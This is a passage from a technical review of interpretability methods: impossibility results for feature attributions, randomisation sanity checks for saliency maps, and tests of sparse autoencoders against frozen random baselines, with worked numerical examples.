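Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would change the decision, the lender can enter a higher income and run the model again. If many changes are possible, the lender can try a random sample. If at least 5% of the permitted changes alter the decision, the lender has a more than 95% chance of finding one in 59 independent tries.

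For well-defined tasks, querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs can outperform much more complex attribution methods. This approach requires access to the model and a clear definition of the permitted changes, and it can miss rare effects. Attributions remain useful for suggesting which changes to try, and they correctly divide the difference from the baseline according to the method's own rule.

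*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem extends beyond the complex functions the theorem assumes. It proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even when a simple function has one group of correlated inputs, and it proposes networks that attribute their answers to groups of inputs instead. The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows how interactions between inputs can make separate scores fail. Setting either input or both to zero lowers the output by 1. Separate scores would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, but a single score of 1 for the pair avoids this conflict.

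*Sum-of-Parts* also criticises the original theorem for offering no clear way forward. That seems unfair, since the theorem came with a recommendation to query the model. However, repeated queries don't produce a better attribution, which the grouped method is meant to do.

### How knowledge of the model helps

The theorem does not apply to linear models because they are simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how far this holds for other classes in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the functions a user considers possible, keep those that match the model's prediction at one input, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step reduces the ways the remaining functions could label a random sample of other inputs.

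By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Having more explanations doesn't change this, as long as their number is finite. Gradients become informative when the user knows that the function's slopes are small and change slowly, and SHAP values become informative for trees of limited depth.

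With a bound on curvature, a user can use the score and slope at one input to limit what the score can be nearby. Suppose a score is 1, its slope is 2, and the slope can change by at most 1 for each unit of distance. If the input increases by one unit, the score must be between 2.5 and 3.5, so the user can rule out a negative score there. Without the bound, the function could turn sharply just beyond the original input, so the user could not rule out a negative score.

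The assumptions that Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state should therefore include facts about the model, such as a limit on its slope. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging or exploring data, but consider them a problem when people rely on them for legal or safety decisions. Their proofs are for tabular data. They note a possible connection to images, where networks trained to resist small alterations often have gradients that are easier for people to interpret.

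Many SHAP values together can justify a limited conclusion. In practice, scientists often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard inputs with small averages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that this is unsafe even when every value is exactly zero. For example, suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²)

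At all four points, the output equals x₁, yet the SHAP value of x₁ is zero. At (1, 0), adding x₁ first changes the average output from 0 to −1, and adding it second changes the output from 0 to 1. These changes cancel. The −1 arises because SHAP also runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as (1, 1), where the output is −3.

Computing SHAP values for those combinations too solves this problem. If an input's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the inputs take separately, the model does not depend on that input for any of these combinations. In the example, x₁ has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1), which reveals the dependence. In practice, a researcher can shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a small average on the shuffled data justifies dropping the input, even with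 KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. This result helps a researcher decide which inputs to discard, but it does not support advising an individual about which input to change.

### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Activation maximisation faces a similar problem, because different functions can have the same maximum. Geirhos and colleagues asked what a user could predict about a unit's activation for a new input from a perfect feature visualisation. They assumed that the user knows which inputs give the unit its lowest and highest activations, along with both values.

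One prediction is always available. If the user guesses halfway between the minimum and the maximum, the error is at most half the range. For most classes of function, no way of using the visualisation can guarantee anything better. The following two functions, for inputs between 0 and 1, show why:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

f₁ and f₂ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Neither function ever decreases, and each consists of two straight pieces, so knowing that a unit is monotonic or piecewise affine doesn't help. Each function has a flat stretch where other inputs tie for the minimum or maximum, but tilting these stretches slightly would remove the ties and barely change the gap between the functions at x = 0.5.

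Geirhos and colleagues also considered an easier task, which is to predict only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Their results are as follows:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can predict its activation | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It belongs to a network that minimises its training loss | No | No |
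| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is affine with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee for the whole class, although particular functions may still be predictable. Convexity helps a little, lowering the proven minimum for the worst error from half the range to a quarter. A limit on the slope helps most when it is just large enough for the function to get from its minimum to its maximum. With one input, the function must then follow a straight line between the two.

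These theorems limit each input to a range, as with pixel brightness. The result for affine functions may seem surprising because, among inputs of a fixed length, the best one for a linear unit points along the weight vector. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a regulariser to the search could make prediction possible in such cases.

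They also built a counterexample into a full image classifier. Let D be the activation of a unit that detects doughnuts, F the activation of a unit that detects feathers, and k a large constant. The new unit computes

ReLU(D − k · z) + ReLU(F + k · z − k)

where z comes from a small classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the images produced during activation maximisation. When z is 1, the first term disappears and the unit outputs F. When z is 0, the second term disappears and it outputs D. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer another unit's visualisation in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

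The theorems show that a visualisation alone can't establish how a unit responds to ordinary inputs. Adding a few of the photographs that activate the unit most wouldn't solve this, because two functions can share several high points and differ elsewhere. The theorems don't affect the use of a visualisation to find an input that strongly activates the unit.

There is evidence that visualisations can nevertheless help people predict which photographs activate a unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this does not contradict their theorems, because people's guesses may work for the particular units tested. For every such unit, there is another function with the same visualisation for which the guesses would fail. These other functions are simple enough for a network to learn, but training may rarely produce them, and the researchers leave open how often it does.

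The researchers tested one prediction of the theory, that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Among 84 units, those whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of activation maximisation tended to be easier for people to interpret (the rank correlation between direction change and interpretability was −0.36). The straightness of the whole search path showed no such relation. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

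### Ranking correlated inputs

Even if an attribution correctly describes one model, the description may change when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study collinear inputs, which are inputs that are strongly correlated with each other. They prove that no ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one input than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
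- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to whether contributions add up to the output. Caraker and colleagues blur the distinction between their theorem and the earlier one by saying that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The two properties can coexist, since Integrated Gradients has both.

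The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, some model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are almost identical measurements of the same quantity. Training with one random seed might produce 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, and another seed might produce 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂. The two models make nearly the same predictions, but the first relies more on x₁ and the second more on x₂. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the same input first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

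Caraker and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The core theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, while the numerical results depend on further axioms. The formalisation also exposed two inconsistencies in their original axioms. Lean can't establish that real training procedures have the Rashomon property. The argument that the property is inevitable under symmetric training includes a step that the researchers describe as informal. The theorem does not apply if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the procedure is built to favour one of the inputs.

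Rankings did change between training runs in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their predictions of how strongly a model favours one input are less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula for gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of decision trees, predicts that a model will use its favoured input 5.26 times as often as another input in the group. The measured ratio was 1.99 for the simplest trees and 1.30 for trees of depth 3.

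Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different seeds and averages the absolute SHAP values. It gives up completeness by reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In tests on artificial data, the order of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 differed between repeated runs 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models.

In that test, DASH ranked every pair instead of reporting ties. The improvement therefore suggests that, in many of the pairs, one input had a slightly higher average importance on the data used. Averaging across models can reveal such a difference, but no number of models can produce a stable order for a true tie. If the difference between two inputs' attributions has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, keeping reversals below 5% requires about 2.71 · σ²/Δ² models. For one pair of inputs in a breast cancer dataset,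 that is about 120 models.

An attribution averaged over models also doesn't measure how one particular model uses its inputs. If a deployed model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, DASH may still report a tie. Similarly, when x₁ and x₂ are equal, both of the example linear models above have the pattern (1, 1), although their weights differ.

The theorem therefore rules out using one model's ranking to decide which of two correlated inputs matters more in general. It also undermines audits whose conclusions are meant to hold after retraining. But it does not rule out a faithful ranking for a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model relies mainly on income after one training run and mainly on the debt-to-income ratio after another. They call a report that names income as the main reason for a rejection a coin flip. That description fits the choice of model,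 but the report could still be correct about the model that rejected the applicant.

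## Randomisation tests of saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two experiments that work for any attribution method, whereas a proof applies only to the methods and networks it describes. Both experiments destroy what a network has learned and then test whether its saliency maps change. If a map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help find a fault in the network.

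### Randomising the weights or the labels

The weight randomisation test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. In the cascading version, the researcher randomises the layers cumulatively, starting with the one that computes the class scores and working down, and makes a new map after each step until no trained weights are left. In the independent version, the researcher randomises one layer and keeps the trained weights in the others, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

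The label randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network of the same design on them. Large networks can memorise shuffled labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until they matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though they did no better than guessing on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or random diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, calls this test extremely time-consuming because of the extra training. Later researchers have mostly used the weight test.

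For the cascading test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also ran both tests on small convolutional and fully connected networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared maps in four ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation with the signs of the attributions
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
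- the structural similarity index (SSIM)
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the maps

To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were close to 0.

| Method | Map after randomisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed when the weights were random | Fail |
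| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, but the outline of the image remained | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation failed the test with random weights. For an X-ray of a hand, it gave practically the same map for a network trained to estimate the patient's age as for one with random weights. Its maps of a handwritten digit did change when the network was trained on random labels, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues describe such methods as independent of the model. This goes slightly too far, because Nie and colleagues found that trained convolutional layers remove some of the background.

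Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure used. On Inception v3, its SSIM was about as high as that of the two failing methods.

### Edges and multiplication by the input

Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its output looks much like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. When a photograph contains one object, people expect the evidence to lie roughly along the object's outline, so they can easily mistake an edge map for an explanation.

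Even the true gradient can highlight edges. Suppose a network applies one filter along a row of pixels, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the activations. The filter computes twice a pixel's brightness minus the brightness of the pixel to its right. For the row (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5), the filter's outputs are 1, 1, −3, 5 and 5, so only the unit at the edge is inactive. The gradients of the network's output with respect to the four inner pixels are 1, −1, 2 and 1. They are the same in the dark and bright areas and differ only at the two pixels beside the edge. This effect occurs whenever an edge switches a unit on or off, which can happen with a random filter as well as a trained one.

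Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the outline for a simpler reason, because they multiply by the input. For example, eight pixels from a handwritten digit might include four background pixels with a value of 0 and four ink pixels with a value of 1. If the slopes for the ink pixels are 2, −1, 1 and −2 in the trained network and 1, 2, −2 and −1 in the random one, the background is zero in both maps after multiplication. The rank correlation between the maps is 0 with signs but 0.78 with absolute values, even though the ink slopes are uncorrelated.

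Results on real networks followed this pattern. The signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the absolute correlation stayed high. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the image again dominated the product, especially for digits on an empty background.

The outline that survives randomisation is a good reason not to judge these maps by eye, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. If the baseline is black, replacing a black pixel with the baseline doesn't change the input to the network, so the pixel's contribution should be zero before and after randomisation.

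### What counts as a change

Adebayo's group first reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that trained and untrained networks give similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test when they kept the signs of its scores. Positive and negative scores have opposite meanings, so dropping the signs discards much of the information in the map.

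Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplication. On an Inception network, removing it from Integrated Gradients roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication. Without it, however, Integrated Gradients is only an average gradient, so it measures sensitivity and its scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

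SSIM has a more general weakness. For two patches A and B at the same position in two maps, it is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the index is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score.

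Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the randomisation test favours gradient maps, because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. They compared it with a test that blurs the highest-scoring parts of an image and records how far the network's confidence falls. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under weight randomisation, but much better under blurring. The researchers accept that blurring is also flawed, because it produces unnatural images. Several of them helped develop LRP, but their argument about noise follows from the formula and doesn't depend on that connection.

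### Whether the map should change

All these measures assume that a faithful map would look different after randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that whether this holds depends on the task. In an MNIST image, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should use it and a random network can respond to nothing else. The maps for the two networks could then be similar and both be correct.

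They treat the task as a confounder, meaning something that affects both the images and the trained network, and average the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) ) · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only ordinary tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image.

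In one case, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of classes and trained a network to classify only the photograph from the first group, which it did with 77% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case, and its maps for random networks looked clearly different. It therefore passed this modified test, as did the plain gradient.

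Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. Their result is also compatible with the proofs that Guided Backpropagation largely ignores the final layers, since the convolutional layers could have filtered out the irrelevant object. But it shows that a failure on digit images can be caused by the images themselves. Yona and Greenfeld add that a test both methods pass may be too weak to use for choosing between them.

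Binder and colleagues make a different objection, about networks with random upper layers and trained lower ones. If the lower layers don't respond to an area of plain grass, no layer above can recover it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank whether or not the upper weights are random. In VGG-16 with every layer above the twelfth randomised, LRP maps still left out the surface of a lake and marked the outline of a fish.

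Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is five times as large as another, and a unit in the layer above gives each an independent random weight with a mean of zero. When the larger activation contributes positively, the smaller one contributes more in only about 6% of cases. The theorem behind this figure covers only one unit, and the figure changes with the number of activations of each size. With 25 small activations for every large one, the small ones together contribute more in 25% of cases.

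Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had hardly changed, so a faithful saliency map should also change little.

These arguments explain why some similarity is normal partway through a cascade. Once every layer is random, no trained features remain, so the arguments don't explain why Guided Backpropagation still gives nearly the same map. The proof of image recovery explains that result better.

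Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) shows the temptation to rank them. After randomising a network's last layer, it reports a rank correlation of 0.18 for its own method, 0.30 for the gradient and 0.49 for deleting one input at a time, and treats its method's low figure as a success. SHAP's correlation was even lower, at 0.11, but that doesn't make SHAP more faithful than the new method.

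### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. It also randomises from the bottom layer upwards, which removes the strongly activated features first.

The averaging raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods and barely affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP's z-plus rule, as Binder's argument predicts. But the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise causes only a small part of the gap, or much of the noise remains after averaging 50 copies.

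Their efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The result is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random. If a map has 70% of its pixels in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94. If the randomised map has 25% in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and the result is 0.47. A faithful method should give a clearly positive result, on the reasoning that a random network's map should contain less information.

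Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. Hedström and colleagues included a random attribution as a control. It generally scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP's ε rule scored below the control, which makes the ranking hard to trust. The entropy also ignores position, so if randomisation moved all the highlights from a cat to the sofa beside it, the score would be zero.

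Hedström and colleagues rated how reliably each test responds to small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the revised versions scored highest in all 16 settings, though often by less than the margin of error. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. Hedström and colleagues also found that every attribution method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passes if the test is scored only as pass or fail. This includes Guided Backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had judged to fail. The two groups disagree partly because nobody has established how much change is enough to pass. Comparing maps with noise shows how unrelated maps score, but there is no comparable score for a faithful method.

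*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends the tests to methods that attach an uncertainty to each attribution. It proposes that this uncertainty should rise when the weights or labels are random.

### Text, object detectors and newer architectures

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients maps became unrelated to the originals as soon as they randomised the first layer, with or without multiplication by the input. Each word has hundreds of input values. Adding their attributions into one score lets positive and negative ones cancel, so little of the input's structure remains.

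They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. But part of this difference comes from the measures. They used cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text and mainly SSIM for images. The signed rank correlations they computed for the image maps also fell to about zero after the first step.

For object detectors, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that the result depended more on the network than on the attribution method. They scored maps by eye on aspects such as texture and whether only the object stood out, using 15 images. A higher score meant greater sensitivity to the weights:

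| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation only modifies the gradient at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method returns the ordinary gradient, and its high score on this model is not evidence for the modified rule. In Faster R-CNN, the maps had a checkerboard pattern that persisted when the weights were random, which kept the SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that Faster R-CNN failed the test, but elsewhere conclude that every method passed because the maps had changed. They also trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random labels, and found that no method failed the label test.

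Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (*Disentangling Visual Transformers*, 2025) tested a transformer-like classifier whose design makes each class score a sum of contributions from image patches. Randomising the final layer brought the absolute correlation between the original and new maps of these contributions below 0.5, and randomising further layers changed it little. They take the low values as evidence that the maps show what the network uses. Because these maps add up exactly to the class score yet keep some similarity when the weights are random, a correlation above zero doesn't necessarily mean that a map is faulty.

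*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) adapted the test to networks that plan delivery routes. Afifi deletes the location that an attribution ranks highest, records how often the network chooses a different next stop, and divides this rate by the rate for a copy with random weights. A ratio near 1 counts as a failure. Networks that encode locations as a graph did better than one that uses attention alone. This version tests the effect on decisions instead of a map's appearance, but a ratio near 1 could also mean that the random network changes its choice whenever any location is deleted.

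### What a pass or a failure justifies

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of tests for explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. However, this sensitivity is necessary only if the correct explanation differs between the original and randomised networks.

If a saliency map stays the same when all the network's weights are randomised, it can't serve alone as evidence of what the network learned, because an untrained network would produce the same map. To reject the method as well, a researcher should repeat the test on a task where training ought to change the answer, such as naming one of two objects. If the map stays the same only when the upper layers are randomised, it may still show what the lower layers pass on, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. If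 the original and randomised maps look similar only when the signs of their values are removed, the problem is how the researcher displayed or compared them.

Passing a randomisation test rules out very little. It shows that a map isn't simply an edge detector's output, but random noise would also pass. The gradient of a linear unit would too, since it is the weight vector and changes completely with the weights. Yet for the filter (1, −1), which recovers a signal found only in the first input, the gradient gives both inputs equal importance.

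Methods that estimate the pattern may score worse on randomisation tests because the pattern depends partly on the data. A linear unit's pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the data, and randomising w leaves Σ unchanged. In the earlier example, replacing the filter (1, −1) with (1, 0.5) changes the pattern from (1, 0) to the direction of (7, 6). The two filters have a cosine of 0.32, but the two patterns have a cosine of 0.76. Some of the similarity that survives randomisation can therefore come from the data, so a smaller change doesn't by itself mean that one method is less faithful than another.

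## Sparse autoencoder features against random baselines

Researchers need labelled examples to build a concept activation vector, so they can only find concepts they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a layer's activations alone, and a language model labels them afterwards. Researchers then have to check that the labels describe something the network learned. They have done this by replacing trained parts with random ones, a similar test to the one Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps.

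### Superposition

Single units are hard to explain because many respond to unrelated things. Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds both to statements about causes and to certain uses of prepositions.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction instead of a unit of its own. The layer's activations are then

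x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input.

Two units can hold three features in this way. For example, "cat" could be the direction (1, 0), "car" (−0.5, 0.87) and "rain" (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes with all three features, so no single label fits it. If only "car" is present, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If "cat" and "car" occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products for both features fall to 0.5, so the scheme works well only when few features are active at once.

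### Training an SAE

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The SAE usually has many times more features than the layer has units. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The second term penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few features per input, but it also shrinks their strengths. For example, if one feature of length 1 reconstructs the input exactly at a strength of 1, the loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest-scoring features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

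A feature's encoder weights are a filter, and its decoder column is a pattern. For a fixed encoder, the decoder with the smallest squared error is cov[x, z] multiplied by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix, which has the same form as the general pattern formula of Haufe and colleagues. An SAE therefore learns filters and patterns together, although its training objective does not refer to concepts.

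### Labels and their scores

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts. There are three common ways to score the predictions:

- **Detection:** the model picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the model sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.
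- **Simulation:** the model predicts the strength of each activation, and the score is the correlation with the true values.

Detection takes little compute, but overly broad labels can score well when the inactive texts are random. Suppose a feature responds only to recipes that contain lemon, and its label is "cooking". Few random texts are about cooking, so the label would separate active from inactive texts almost perfectly, even though the feature is inactive on most cooking texts.

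### Looking for 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations. They built each 100-dimensional activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, then looked for the SAE feature closest to each true direction.

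When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries) SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. Yet these three SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.67, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. An SAE can evidently reconstruct its input fairly well without learning the right features, even when those features can be recovered, as TopK's success shows.

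In a more realistic version, the most common feature could appear in about 1 of every 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 of 300,000. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four architectures. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With those frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that learns only these can explain much of the variance. The low recovery matters to anyone who uses SAEs to look for rare concepts.

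The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real network. On a benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and its closest match, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other architectures at the same sparsity setting.

### Three frozen baselines

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three versions that keep one part at or near its random starting values:

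- **Frozen Decoder** has random directions and learns only when to use them. It tests whether an SAE needs to learn its patterns.
- **Frozen Encoder** has random filters and learns only their thresholds and the decoder. It tests whether an SAE needs to learn which inputs activate each feature.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder** learns its directions but must keep each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. It tests whether small adjustments are enough.

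The researchers chose the Soft-Frozen Decoder after noticing that an ordinary SAE's reconstruction had nearly stopped improving after 5% of training, while most of its directions were still close to where they began.

The comparison with random baselines used two tests of individual features in addition to reconstruction and label scores. Sparse probing picks the one feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Causal editing replaces some of the feature values for one word with those for another. For example, replacing some values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" might make the model output that Paris is in Japan, but it should still output that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

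The best baselines came close to the trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three figures. The Soft-Frozen Decoder supplied the first and third, and the Frozen Decoder the second. These are the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 active features:

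| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing result undermines the usual evaluations most, because with 73,728 features, one will probably correlate with any given concept even if its direction is random. The label scores are not much more reassuring, since about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's features scored above 0.7 even though their filters were random.

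The Soft-Frozen Decoder is a much weaker baseline than its name suggests, because it still has room to learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly. However, each direction only has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting position, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the decoder's editing score only to 0.68, but that limit still allows a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature to reach a cosine of 0.31 with it.

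The Frozen Decoder is closer to a truly random baseline, although its best version also used directions sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. It did clearly worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction and editing.

The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5 rather than 0, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0 for changing the fact and 1 for preserving the rest. One Frozen Decoder on Llama failed to train and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.49. The trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on Llama and 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma. The baselines matched them there because almost none of the edits worked. In layer 12, the Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is much closer to 0.5 than to the trained SAE's 0.72.

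In 30 comparisons, with three training runs for each SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With so few runs, the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how people evaluate SAEs and is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each measure. It would also help to know what a perfect SAE would score, since a gap of 0.03 could be most of the possible improvement over a baseline or very little of it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes such a control on artificial data, using an "oracle" that has the true directions and activations. It also includes SAEs with random weights.

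### SAEs on random transformers

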